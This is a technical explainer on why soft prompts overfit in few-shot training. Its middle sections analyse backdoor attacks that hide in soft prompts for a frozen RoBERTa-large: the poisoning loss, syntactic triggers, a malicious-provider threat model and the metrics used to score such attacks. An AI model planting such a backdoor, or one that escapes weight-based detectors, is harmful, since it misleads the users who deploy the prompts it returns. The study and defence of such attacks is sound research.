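# Overfitting in few-shot soft prompt tuning and its effects on backdoor success and clean accuracy

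## Soft prompts, few-shot training and backdoors

Soft prompt tuning adapts a pre-trained language model to a task by training a short sequence of vectors and placing it in front of every input, while leaving the model's weights unchanged. One copy of the model can then serve many tasks, each with its own sequence. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) proposed the method in this form in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They found that, on a model of 11 billion parameters and with full training sets, it matched the accuracy of retraining every weight.

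In few-shot training, the developer has only a handful of labelled examples, often 16 per class. A soft prompt trained on so few examples tends to overfit, meaning that it fits them in ways that do not carry over to new inputs. Overfitting is also a problem for an attacker who wants to hide a backdoor in the prompt, which is a behaviour that appears only when an input has some chosen feature. The attacker's prompt must learn from the same few examples to handle ordinary inputs correctly and inputs with that feature incorrectly. Most measurements of these effects date from 2021 to 2024 and were made on models that are small by present standards.

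The running example uses SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The model is RoBERTa-large, which Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, produced by changing how the earlier model BERT was trained. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists it with 355 million parameters, 24 layers and internal vectors of 1,024 numbers. The developer trains 20 prompt tokens on 32 reviews, 16 from each class. *TrojFSP* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) used this set-up to study backdoors.

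### How a frozen model classifies a review

RoBERTa is a masked language model, pre-trained to fill in blanked-out words. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, used this ability to classify text. They added "It was" and a blank after a review, then compared the model's scores for two words that could fill the blank, "great" for the positive class and "terrible" for the negative one. After "No reason to watch it." the model should score "terrible" higher. The fixed text around the review is called the template, and the mapping from classes to words is called the verbalizer.

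The model first looks up a vector of 1,024 numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one). Its 24 layers then mix these vectors, so that the vector at the blank comes to depend on the whole review. Call that final vector **h**. The model also holds a scoring vector **w** for every word in its vocabulary, and the dot product of **w** and **h** measures how well the word fits the blank. Writing *v*(*y*) for the word that stands for class *y*, the probability of the class is

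$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_{v(y)} \cdot \mathbf{h})}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\mathbf{w}_{v(y')} \cdot \mathbf{h})}$$

where the sum runs over the classes, here two. Nothing in this formula is new to the model, so it works before any training on reviews. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Prompt Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, list 83.6% accuracy on SST-2 for RoBERTa-large with a hand-written template and no examples at all. Always guessing the commoner class would give 50.9%.

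### Placing trainable vectors in front

Zheng and colleagues use an even plainer template, the review followed by "is" and a blank, and put 20 soft prompt tokens at the start. These tokens form a matrix *P* with 20 rows and 1,024 columns. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) defines a soft prompt as a matrix of vectors joined to the front of the embedded input, essentially the same definition Lester and colleagues gave four years earlier. Unlike a word in a hand-written prompt, which must use one of the roughly 50,000 vectors in RoBERTa's vocabulary, a soft prompt token can take any value and need not lie near any word's vector.

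Training looks for the matrix that makes the correct labels most probable:

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{32} \log p(y_i \mid x_i;\, P,\, \theta), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed}$$

Here *θ* stands for all 355 million weights of the model. At each step, the training program measures the loss, works backward through all 24 layers to calculate how a small change in each entry of *P* would affect it, and moves *P* in the direction that lowers the loss. This calculation uses the model's weights, but the program updates only *P*.

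A soft prompt of 20 tokens, each made of 1,024 numbers, has 20,480 trainable parameters. With 32 training examples, that is 640 parameters per example. The usual alternative to a template is a new output layer, which for two classes on RoBERTa-large has 2,048 parameters, a tenth as many as the soft prompt. Gao and colleagues considered even that a lot to learn from 32 examples. But the number of parameters alone does not determine how badly a method will overfit, since the same team updated the model's hundreds of millions of weights on 32 examples and got good results.

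Earlier work gives some support for a prompt length of 20 tokens. Lester and colleagues tried prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 tokens and saw only marginal gains beyond 20. But they trained on full data sets for 30,000 steps, and each batch had 32 examples, as many as the entire training set here.

The developer also needs a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate. In few-shot work, this set is conventionally no larger than the training set. Gao and colleagues insist on this limit because a larger validation set would give the developer extra data. With only 32 validation reviews, each one changes the measured accuracy by about three percentage points, so the set gives only a coarse check on overfitting. Researchers therefore average over several runs or several random draws of the examples. Zheng and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 78.1% on SST-2 over five runs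 for an unpoisoned soft prompt, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

That is lower than the 83.6% that the hand-written prompt reaches without training. The two figures come from different papers with different templates, and Zheng and colleagues do not name their label words, so those choices may explain part of the gap. The result is still poor given 32 labelled examples.

### Planting a backdoor

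A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when an input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. The target class is the label the attacker wants every triggered input to receive. In the running example, if the target class is negative, the attacker wants the model to label a glowing review negative when it contains the trigger and positive when it doesn't. A trigger can be a particular word, but Zheng and colleagues use a particular sentence structure instead, so that no single word looks out of place.

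In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to positive reviews and changes their labels to negative. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already negative, so every label stays correct. Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot in the data, but the model probably learns the trigger less strongly because the wording of a negative review already accounts for its label. Zheng and colleagues train on triggered examples that carry the target label whatever their original class, as do Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022) in *BadPrompt*.

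The attacker then minimises a joint loss, one sum over clean examples and one over triggered examples:

$$L(P) = \sum_{(x,y) \in D_c} \ell\big(f(x; P),\, y\big) \; + \sum_{x \in D_p} \ell\big(f(x \oplus \tau; P),\, y_t\big)$$

Here, *D_c* is the clean set, *D_p* the set of examples chosen for poisoning, *x* ⊕ *τ* an example with the trigger, *y_t* the target class, *f* the prompted model's output, and *ℓ* the same log-probability loss as before. The first sum trains the prompt for ordinary accuracy, and the second trains it for the backdoor. Both depend on the same 20,480 numbers in the prompt, so a change that lowers one sum can raise the other. Because both sums cover only training examples, an attacker can reduce the whole expression almost to zero and still have a prompt with which the model misclassifies new reviews or responds to the trigger only in the training sentences.

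Papers differ in how they construct the clean and poisoned sets. Suppose the attacker poisons 8 of the 32 reviews. Zheng and colleagues keep the 8 originals in the clean sum of the loss and add triggered copies to the second sum, which makes 40 terms. Cai and colleagues remove the poisoned examples from the clean set, which leaves 24 clean terms and 8 triggered ones. Both methods change the number of examples per label, and with 16 per class that change is large.

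### Two scores

Researchers judge the result by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy (CDA, CA or BA) is the backdoored system's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the system assigns to the target class. The predictions below are invented, and the target class is negative.

| Review | True label | Prediction without trigger | Prediction with trigger |
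| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | positive | positive | negative |
| 2 | positive | positive | negative |
| 3 | positive | positive | positive |
| 4 | positive | negative | negative |
| 5 | negative | negative | negative |
| 6 | negative | negative | negative |
| 7 | negative | negative | negative |
| 8 | negative | positive | negative |

Without the trigger, the system gets six of eight reviews right, so clean accuracy is 75%. The attack success rate depends on which reviews it includes. With the trigger, the system labels seven of the eight reviews negative, a rate of 87.5%. But reviews 5 to 8 really are negative, so an attacker gains nothing when the system labels them that way. Among the four positive reviews, the attack succeeds on three, or 75%. If review 4 is also excluded, because the system got it wrong even without the trigger, the attack succeeds on two of three, or 67%.

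Papers measure attack success differently. Zheng and colleagues count the share of triggered inputs classified as the target class, but do not specify whether they include inputs that already belonged to that class. Cai and colleagues count misclassifications among inputs the system had classified correctly, and say they put the trigger into every test input. Taken literally, that rule would cap the score near 50% on a balanced two-class test, because inputs already in the target class are not misclassified when they stay there. They report 97.1% on SST-2, so they presumably exclude those inputs or count them as successes. Small differences in attack success between papers therefore mean little.

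Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy is informative alone. A prompt that makes the model answer "negative" to everything has an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of about 50%. Cai and colleagues saw something close to this when they applied two older attacks to few-shot prompts. Those attacks had the highest success rates of the five methods compared, but clean accuracy was around 50% on the two-class data sets. A reader also needs the accuracy of a prompt trained on the same examples without poisoning, which is 78.1% in the running example. A backdoored prompt with a clean accuracy of 77% would raise little suspicion there, but the same score would be a conspicuous drop for a system that normally scores above 90%.

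### How the prompt reaches its victim

In the usual threat model, the attacker is a malicious service provider. A user picks an open-source model, sends the provider a small labelled data set, and asks for a prompt that adapts the model to the task. The provider trains the prompt with the joint loss and returns it. The user tests it on some reviews, sees normal accuracy, and deploys it. Zheng et al. and Cai et al. both assume this kind of attacker, with full access to the model and the training examples, although in Cai et al. the user receives a trained model as well as a prompt.

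This gives the attacker a lot of control. The attacker relabels examples after the user has handed over the data, so a user who rereads all 32 labels will find them correct. Keeping the labels clean would matter more to an outsider who had to slip examples into a data set that somebody else checks. The attacker lacks only data, and even that is partly an assumption, because a dishonest provider could collect more film reviews. The 16-shot limit is more natural for tasks where labelled text is scarce.

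The user receives a file of 20,480 numbers, about 80 kilobytes at four bytes each. Reading the numbers reveals little. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to their trained prompt tokens and could interpret only the class names they had used to initialize the prompt. The model stays clean, which Zheng and colleagues count as an advantage for the attacker because a detector that examines the model's weights will find no backdoor.

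### Frozen models and updated models

That advantage exists only if the model is frozen, and many methods with "prompt" in their name do not freeze it. DART, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains continuous vectors for the template and the label words, much as soft prompt tuning does. According to the paper's appendix, training also covers the "global parameters", so all of the model's weights change too. Papers can also differ on whether the same method freezes the model. Li and colleagues describe P-tuning, another continuous-prompt method, as leaving the model frozen, but Cai and colleagues attack P-tuning using a loss that includes the model's parameters among those to be trained.

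Freezing makes a large difference at this scale. In the table below, the results for the untrained prompt, the new output layer and DART come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for the soft prompt on RoBERTa-large come from Zheng and colleagues. The T5-XXL figures come from *PPT: Pre-trained Prompt Tuning for Few-shot Learning* (Gu, Han and colleagues, 2021), which used a 100-token prompt. Every trained system used 32 examples from SST-2.

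| System | Numbers trained | Accuracy (%) | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large, hand-written prompt, no training | 0 | 83.6 | – |
| RoBERTa-large, frozen, soft prompt | 20,480 | 78.1 | 2.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, all weights, new output layer | about 355 million | 81.4 | 3.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, all weights, DART | about 355 million | 93.5 | 0.5 |
| T5-XXL, frozen, soft prompt | about 410,000 | 70.5 | 15.5 |
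| T5-XXL, all weights | 11 billion | 91.4 | 0.8 |

Zheng and colleagues describe few-shot prompt tuning as comparable in performance to full-model tuning, citing Gu and colleagues. However, Gu and colleagues got comparable results with Pre-trained Prompt Tuning, which first trains the prompt on large amounts of unlabelled text. Their plain soft prompt scored 21 points lower than full-model tuning.

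Changing the label words gives some idea of how much training the model's own weights helps. With the "It was" template, Gao and colleagues replaced "great" and "terrible" with "dog" and "cat" and trained all of RoBERTa-large; accuracy fell from 92.7% to 86.2%. Gu and colleagues made the same replacement with a soft prompt on frozen T5-XXL, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 60.0%. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it fits the idea that full fine-tuning can teach a model a new use for a word, while a soft prompt mostly has to work with the uses the model already has.

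Whether the model's weights are frozen also matters for attacks. Cai and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 92.0% and an attack success rate of 97.1% for BadPrompt on SST-2, with DART as the victim and the model's weights trainable. Zheng and colleagues reran BadPrompt with 16 examples per class and RoBERTa-large frozen, and got 68.0% and 86.1%. Compared with the unpoisoned accuracy in each setting, the loss in clean accuracy rose from about 1.5 points to about 10. The exact size of the change is somewhat uncertain, because a rival team did the rerun and the two papers define attack success differently. Even so, BadPrompt's original scores are not evidence of how it performs on frozen models. Two earlier attacks, Poisoned Prompt Tuning and PromptAttack, do keep the model frozen, but according to Zheng and colleagues they need hundreds of examples to work well.

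## Why a soft prompt overfits a handful of examples

Zheng and colleagues observed this overfitting when they trained a backdoored 20-token prompt for RoBERTa-large on SST-2. The training loss fell rapidly towards zero, while the loss on test reviews did not converge and stayed 50 to 85% higher.

If the training loss fell almost to zero, the test loss can't have been only 50 to 85% higher at the end of training. It would then have been close to zero too, and the model would have classified nearly every review correctly. But clean accuracy was only 64.2% when Zheng and colleagues trained all 20 tokens on poisoned data. In a two-class task, each wrong answer adds a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so the average loss on clean test reviews must have been at least about 0.25. Either the 50 to 85% comes from an earlier stage of training, or the training loss levelled off somewhat above zero.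 The test loss was clearly higher than the training loss, but it is hard to say by how much.

They blame the high dimension of the prompt, so they train one token instead of 20, which raised clean accuracy to 77.5%. This reduces the number of trained tokens, but it also keeps the other 19 as they were in a clean prompt that already worked. They report the loss gap only for 20 tokens, so it is unclear whether the gap was smaller with one.

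### Counting parameters

One token still has 1,024 trainable numbers, or 32 for every training review. Suppose training moves the prompt by a small amount *δ*. To a first approximation, the model's preference for "positive" over "negative" on the 32 reviews changes by

$$\Delta s \approx J\,\delta$$

where *J* has one row per review and one column per trainable number. With one token, *J* is 32 by 1,024. If its rows are linearly independent, some *δ* produces any set of 32 changes, including the changes needed to fit 32 random labels. A prompt of 20 tokens has 20 times as many columns, but one token already has more than enough. The number of parameters therefore can't explain by itself why one token overfits less. (The approximation holds only for small movements, and fitting awkward labels may need large ones.)

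Extra tokens do make fitting faster. Under gradient descent, the speed depends on the eigenvalues of a 32-by-32 matrix, which is a sum with one term per token:

$$JJ^{\top} = \sum_{k=1}^{20} J_k J_k^{\top}$$

Each added token can raise these eigenvalues but never lower them. With the same learning rate and number of steps, a 20-token prompt should therefore fit its training reviews at least as closely as a one-token prompt. The one-token prompt may overfit less partly because it has not fit the training reviews as closely, much as if the attacker had stopped training early. Testing this would require comparing the two prompts at the same training loss.

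### How much one vector can hold

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a single input vector can hold. For each text, they placed a separate vector in front of it and trained only that vector, keeping the language model frozen, until the model could reproduce the text. They counted a text as recovered if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for passages of up to 1,568 tokens from books.

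Their test with random words is more relevant to overfitting, because the model can't guess random words from grammar or context and has to get them from the vector. Llama-3.1-8B still recovered up to 792 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues also measured the stored information in bits, as the drop in the model's uncertainty about the text when the vector is present:

$$C_H = H_{\text{LM}} - H_{\text{LM+[mem]}}$$

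For random words, this came to about 4,500 bits with Llama-3.1-8B and about 630 bits with Pythia-410M, which is not much larger than RoBERTa-large. An arbitrary labelling of 32 two-class reviews takes only 32 bits, so by the smaller figure one vector has room for the labels about 20 times over. The comparison is inexact because a soft prompt that memorises labels must also make the model distinguish between the reviews, and because RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of generating text.

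Capacity also depended on the frozen model. Among models with about a billion parameters and input vectors of the same size, the longest recoverable text ranged from 128 to 512 tokens. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, at least for the smallest model, Pythia-160M, which recovered 80 tokens from one vector and 2,016 from 32. So 20 prompt tokens can store far more than one, but one is already enough to memorise a 16-shot training set.

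Soft prompts can also reach perfect training accuracy quickly. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) tested them on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Even without the paper's proposed method, they got every training problem right after 118 iterations for Gemma-2B-IT and 7 for the larger Qwen1.5-14B.

### Bounds on the gap

For prompts made of ordinary words, counting does give a useful limit. A vocabulary of *T* tokens allows about *T^L* prompts of length *L*. A textbook argument then bounds the difference between training and test error for all of them at once, with probability 1 − *δ* (here *δ* is the chance that the bound fails):

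$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{L \ln T + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 32 examples and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is 0.46 for a one-token prompt and 1.85 for a 20-token prompt. The second bound is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) contains a similar bound for transformers, where the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to prompt length. A matching construction shows that this dependence can't be improved in general.

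A soft prompt token can take any value, so there is no list of prompts to count. PAC-Bayes bounds use a distance instead. They compare a distribution over prompts fixed before training (the prior) with one chosen after training (the posterior), and the gap grows with the divergence between them divided by the number of examples. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) derives a bound with this scaling. If both distributions are normal with width *σ*, one centred on the starting prompt *P*₀ and the other on the trained prompt *P*, the divergence is

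$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert P - P_0 \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The number of entries in *P* no longer appears. What remains is how far training moved the prompt and how much random disturbance the prompt can take before the model starts to misclassify, which limits how large *σ* can be. On this view, a 20-token prompt need not generalise worse than a one-token prompt. In the linear approximation above, a longer prompt can even fit the same labels with less total movement.

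The choice of prior matters a lot when data are scarce. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) obtains informative bounds for text prompts by using a data-dependent prior based on a language model's estimate of how plausible each prompt is. This works because the prompts are text, which soft prompts are not. None of the three recent theoretical papers gives a figure for the gap that Zheng and colleagues measured.

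### What changes during training

The most detailed account of how the gap develops comes from work on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector **z**, and a text encoder, which turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector **w**. To classify a picture, it takes the dot product of **z** with each class's vector, scales the results by a constant, and turns them into probabilities as RoBERTa does for its label words.

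The CoOp (Context Optimization) method replaces "a photo of a" with 16 trainable vectors that all classes share, and keeps the class name. This prompt changes the class vectors but not the image vector, whereas the prompt in the film-review example changes how the model processes the input and leaves the scoring vectors fixed.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, tracked CoOp over 50 epochs (passes over the training set) on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, with one example per class. Test accuracy rose for about 10 epochs and then declined until the end. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only that would have missed the decline in accuracy.

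They suspected that early training picks up features that carry over to new pictures, while later training picks up features peculiar to the examples. To look for a change, they saved the prompt after every epoch and wrote each saved prompt as one long row of numbers. They stacked the rows from epochs 1 to 10 into one matrix *V*, and those from epochs 31 to 50 into another. After centring each matrix, they found the few directions that best describe how the prompt moved:

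$$\min_{U} \lVert V - V U^{\top} U \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to } UU^{\top} = I$$

The paper prints a maximum here, presumably by mistake. The rows of *U* are the directions. In each period, a single direction accounted for about 90% of the variation. The inner product of the early and late directions, which would be 1 or −1 if they lay along the same line, was −0.010 on Caltech101, −0.012 on Oxford Pets, and about −0.055 on both Stanford Cars and DTD, a texture dataset.

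Ma and colleagues conclude that the prompt learns different features early and late in training, but the inner products are weak evidence for this. In this version of CLIP, CoOp's 16 vectors have 512 numbers each, or 8,192 in all, and two random directions in a space that large typically have an inner product of about 0.011 in magnitude. The near-zero values show that the prompt did not keep moving in the same direction, but they don't show whether the later direction is harmful.

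The next experiment tests that. Ma and colleagues retrained the prompt twice from the same starting point, each time keeping only the part of every gradient that lay along the chosen directions:

$$v \leftarrow v - \alpha\, U^{\top}U\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}$$

where *v* is the prompt written as one long vector and *α* is the learning rate. With the early directions, test accuracy rose to its peak and never dropped. With the late directions, it rose and then fell, much as in ordinary training. Both runs confined the prompt to a few directions, so the restriction alone can't explain the difference. Still, the late directions can't be purely spurious, or accuracy would not have risen at first. Ma and colleagues explain the rise by noting that the calculation ignores the order of the saved prompts.

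### The projection as a remedy

Ma and colleagues turned the test into a method called Subspace Prompt Tuning (SubPT). The developer trains once, extracts the directions from the early epochs, and trains again using only those directions. The table shows test accuracy with one example per class for different numbers of epochs counted as early.

| Epochs used to find the directions | Caltech101 (%) | Food101 (%) |
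| --- | --- | --- |
| No projection | 87.37 | 74.52 |
| 1–10 | 88.72 | 77.18 |
| 1–20 | 88.76 | 75.83 |
| 1–30 | 88.80 | 75.52 |
| 1–40 | 88.48 | 75.02 |
| 1–50 (all) | 88.19 | 74.45 |

On Food101, projecting onto directions from the full run gains nothing, so the whole benefit comes from using early directions. On Caltech101, the same projection gains 0.8 points out of a possible 1.4, so part of the improvement may come from having fewer directions. These figures are averages over three seeds, and differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean little.

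Restricting the prompt to a small number of directions improved accuracy, and the exact number hardly mattered. With four examples per class, accuracy on Food101 stayed between 77.6 and 78.0% whether training used 5 directions or 30. The unrestricted prompt, which could move in 8,192 directions, reached 73.5%.

Changing the number of tokens had a less regular effect. Ma and colleagues also trained CoOp with 4, 16 and 60 tokens on half of each data set's classes. The accuracies were 93.8, 94.0 and 93.2% on Caltech101, and 76.8, 78.6 and 74.8% on Food101. Sixty tokens did worst on both, but four did worse than 16, so accuracy did not simply fall as parameters were added. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) has a similar pattern for prompts moved from one model to another. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-base, accuracy rose from 84.2% with 5 tokens to 87.4% with 50,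 then fell to 85.3% with 200. Because these prompts were transferred, the result is only loosely relevant to few-shot training.

SubPT improves accuracy only modestly on average when the test classes are the ones used in training. Across 11 data sets with four examples per class, it raised average accuracy from 72.1 to 72.6%, but accuracy fell by more than three points on two of them. For classes absent from training, the average rose more, from 58.8 to 62.3%, though CLIP with a hand-written prompt scored 69.1%. Poor performance on new classes is a different failure from poor performance on new examples of the same classes. *TextReg* (2026) draws a similar distinction for text prompts, where an optimised prompt can do well on held-out examples from the original source and still get worse on related tasks. A sentiment prompt has the same two classes in training and use, so the half-point gain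 is more relevant.

Ma and colleagues set the early period to 10 epochs for one example per class and 50 epochs for 16, but used the whole run on two data sets where they saw no overfitting. This choice is also difficult in practice because detecting overfitting requires held-out data, and they reject early stopping because a validation set is unrealistic in few-shot work.

### Wrong labels

A soft prompt with room to memorise its training examples will not necessarily do so. Wrong labels are a good test, because a prompt can fit them only by memorising. In *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained CoOp prompts with 16 examples per class after giving some of the images random wrong labels. They compared this with training other parts of the system on the same data. The table lists test accuracy on Oxford Pets, averaged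 over four runs.

| Trained part | All labels correct | 25% wrong | 50% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New linear classifier on image vectors | 74.8 | 56.0 | 36.6 |
| Whole text encoder | 84.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 |
| Class-name vectors only | 85.0 | 71.0 | 53.2 |
| Shared prompt and class-name vectors | 85.4 | 68.7 | 50.5 |
| Shared prompt only | 87.9 | 81.2 | 73.1 |

When half the labels were wrong, the shared prompt lost about 15 points, while the alternatives lost 32 to 43. On the other three data sets in the main comparison, the shared prompt lost 12 to 17. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the fixed class names. The frozen encoder places similar breeds near each other and different ones apart, and a prompt shared by all classes has to work within that arrangement. If training can also change the class names, it can move a single class to fit a mislabelled photograph.

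They also compared the gradients from 64 correctly labelled and 64 wrongly labelled images during training. Relative to the correctly labelled images, the wrongly labelled ones had less influence on a soft prompt than on a linear classifier.

This resistance may not extend far beyond random errors in tasks with many classes. Oxford Pets has 37 breeds, so when half the labels are wrong, the errors scatter over 36 alternatives and the right breed is still by far the most common label for its own photographs. In a two-class task, flipping half the labels at random leaves nothing to learn. When Wu and colleagues instead made every wrong label the incorrect class that CLIP scored highest, accuracy on Oxford Pets fell to 66.6%, compared with 73.1% for random errors. A backdoor attacker's wrong labels are even more systematic, because they all name the same class and come with a trigger, which gives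 the prompt a consistent pattern to learn.

### Overfitting, instability and failure to fit

A low few-shot score can have causes other than overfitting. If training never lowers the loss on the 32 examples, the prompt has failed to fit them. If some random seeds give a good prompt and others a useless one, the optimisation is unstable. To tell these problems apart, readers need the training loss and results from several seeds, because a table of average test accuracies may hide the difference.

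Gu and colleagues trained a soft prompt for T5-XXL on 32 examples from SST-2 and report an average accuracy of 70.5% over five runs, with a spread of 15.5 points. Some of the runs did no better than guessing. When they trained on all of SST-2, a soft prompt reached 96.8%, slightly above the 96.1% from updating the whole model. A good prompt therefore exists, but training on 32 examples often fails to find it. Without the training losses, it is hard to say whether the bad runs memorised their examples or never fitted them.

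Some of Gu and colleagues' other runs look more like failure to fit. When they started the prompt from the vectors of real words instead of random numbers, average accuracy on SST-2 dropped to between 57 and 59%, close to chance, with spreads of only 3 to 4 points. They also found that soft prompts converge much more slowly than full-model tuning, so some runs may have needed more steps. Their remedy, a prompt pre-trained on unlabelled text, reached 93.5% with the same 32 examples and the same 410,000 trainable numbers, so the size of the prompt evidently wasn't what limited the accuracy of the ordinary runs.

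The results on RoBERTa-large look more like overfitting. The score of Zheng and colleagues' unpoisoned prompt varied by only 2.2 points between runs, and when they trained a poisoned prompt, the loss on the training reviews fell while the test loss stayed high. But they give no loss curve for the unpoisoned prompt, which scored 78.1%, so slow or incomplete training could still account for part of its poor score.

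Prompt tuning remains unstable with newer models. In 2025, Li and colleagues listed sensitivity to the learning rate and the starting values among its open problems. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tests soft prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text. The model had to locate objects in aerial, medical and other specialised pictures after training on a 10-shot set. Prompts of one to three tokens, with about 7,000 trainable numbers on average, reached an average precision (a standard measure of detection accuracy) of 14.2 out of 100. This matched the best result from LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices throughout the model and here used 174.6 million trainable numbers.

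The soft prompts varied more between seeds than LoRA did, and the paper reports a spread of 20 to 28%. This is probably because LoRA adjusts every layer, whereas a soft prompt acts only at the input, far from the loss, so its starting values and position matter a lot. Starting from the vector for a blank space worked better than starting from meaningful words, as Gu and colleagues also found on T5-XXL. Putting the tokens between the image and the text instead of in front raised the average score from 8.4 to 10.0. With seed effects this large, a difference of a few percent between two few-shot prompts, each trained once, is no evidence that either overfits less.

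## Removing harmful prompt tokens in ordinary tuning

If some of a prompt's tokens have picked up quirks of the training examples, deleting them might improve the prompt. Fang Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *XPROMPT*. They trained a 20-token prompt for T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model that turns one text into another, and then masked the tokens that seemed least important. Accuracy on WSC, a task about what a pronoun refers to, rose from 86.5% to 89.4%, whereas masking the same number of tokens at random lowered it to 85.6%. Accuracy also rose on the other two tasks they tried, and they concluded that some trained tokens do harm.

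### From 20 tokens to a few pieces

XPrompt starts by training the whole prompt in the usual way, here for 100 epochs. The developer then scores each token's importance by how much the loss changes when the token is scaled slightly up or down, and removes the lowest-scoring tokens.

The remaining tokens may still contain useless parts. The developer therefore cuts each token into 16 equal pieces, scores the pieces in the same way, and sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero. In T5-XL, a token has 2,048 numbers, so each piece has 128. The developer then retrains what is left with the original settings. Fang Ma and colleagues searched over pruning rates from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points.

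The idea comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone. The original method resets the weights that survive pruning to their initial values before retraining. XPrompt instead resets them to their values at the end of the first training run, so it is closer to ordinary pruning followed by more training.

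Fang Ma and colleagues tested XPrompt on seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, using the full training sets. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Parameters | Soft prompt | XPrompt | All weights trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 78.10 | 81.36 | 84.65 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 86.36 | 89.32 | 89.57 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 90.76 | 92.64 | 91.97 |

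The last column comes from another team's experiments, so small differences from it mean little. Averaged over four tasks on T5-XL, pruning only whole tokens gained 2.5 points, pruning only pieces of tokens gained about as much, and doing both gained 3.6.

The share of the prompt that survived pruning on T5-XL ranged from 71.25% on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) to 1.25% on RTE (whether one sentence follows from another). For RTE, that left four pieces, or 512 numbers, a quarter of one token. The share did not follow the amount of training data. RTE has 2,500 training examples and kept the least, while COPA, a task about causes and effects, has 400 and kept 37%. If pruning worked by matching the size of the prompt to the size of the data set, RTE would probably have kept more than COPA.

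### Deriving the importance score

To score the tokens, multiply each token vector **p**_k by a number γ_k, called its mask:

$$\hat{\mathbf{p}}_k = \gamma_k\, \mathbf{p}_k$$

Setting γ_k to 1 leaves the token alone and setting it to 0 wipes it out. Let *ℓ_n* be the loss on example *n*. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to the mask, taken at γ_k = 1, is

$$d_{kn} = \frac{\partial \ell_n}{\partial \gamma_k} = \mathbf{p}_k \cdot \frac{\partial \ell_n}{\partial \mathbf{p}_k}$$

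This derivative is the dot product of the token with its gradient, which ordinary training already calculates. Suppose a token has only two numbers, (2, −1), and its gradient on some example is (−0.15, 0.20). The derivative is −0.30 − 0.20 = −0.50, so making the token 1% longer would lower the loss on that example by about 0.005.

The importance score is the average size of these derivatives over *N* examples:

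$$I_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lvert d_{kn} \rvert$$

Here are invented derivatives for three tokens and four examples. The first entry is the one just calculated.

| Token | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average with sign | Importance score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.005 | 0.04 |
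| 3 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.20 |

XPrompt would remove token 2, which hardly affects the loss. But token 3 is the harmful one, because its derivative is positive on every example, so shrinking the token would lower the loss on all of them. To a first approximation, removing a token changes the loss by −*d_kn*, so removing token 3 should lower the average loss by 0.20. XPrompt keeps token 3 because taking the absolute value of the derivative discards its sign.

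A low score identifies tokens that matter little, and a token that consistently does harm gets a high score. Fang Ma and colleagues write that a low score means a small or even negative contribution, but only the claim that the contribution is small follows from the formula.

Keeping the sign wouldn't solve the problem if the developer scores the tokens on the training set. Once training has reached a minimum, the average gradient for each token is zero:

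$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d_{kn} = \mathbf{p}_k \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \ell_n}{\partial \mathbf{p}_k} = 0$$

No token then looks harmful on average across the training examples, even if it badly affects new inputs. Token 3 in the table could therefore only occur before training has finished, or on new examples. The importance score then reflects only how much a token's effect varies between training examples. Finding the tokens that hurt generalisation would require held-out examples, and a few-shot developer has very few.

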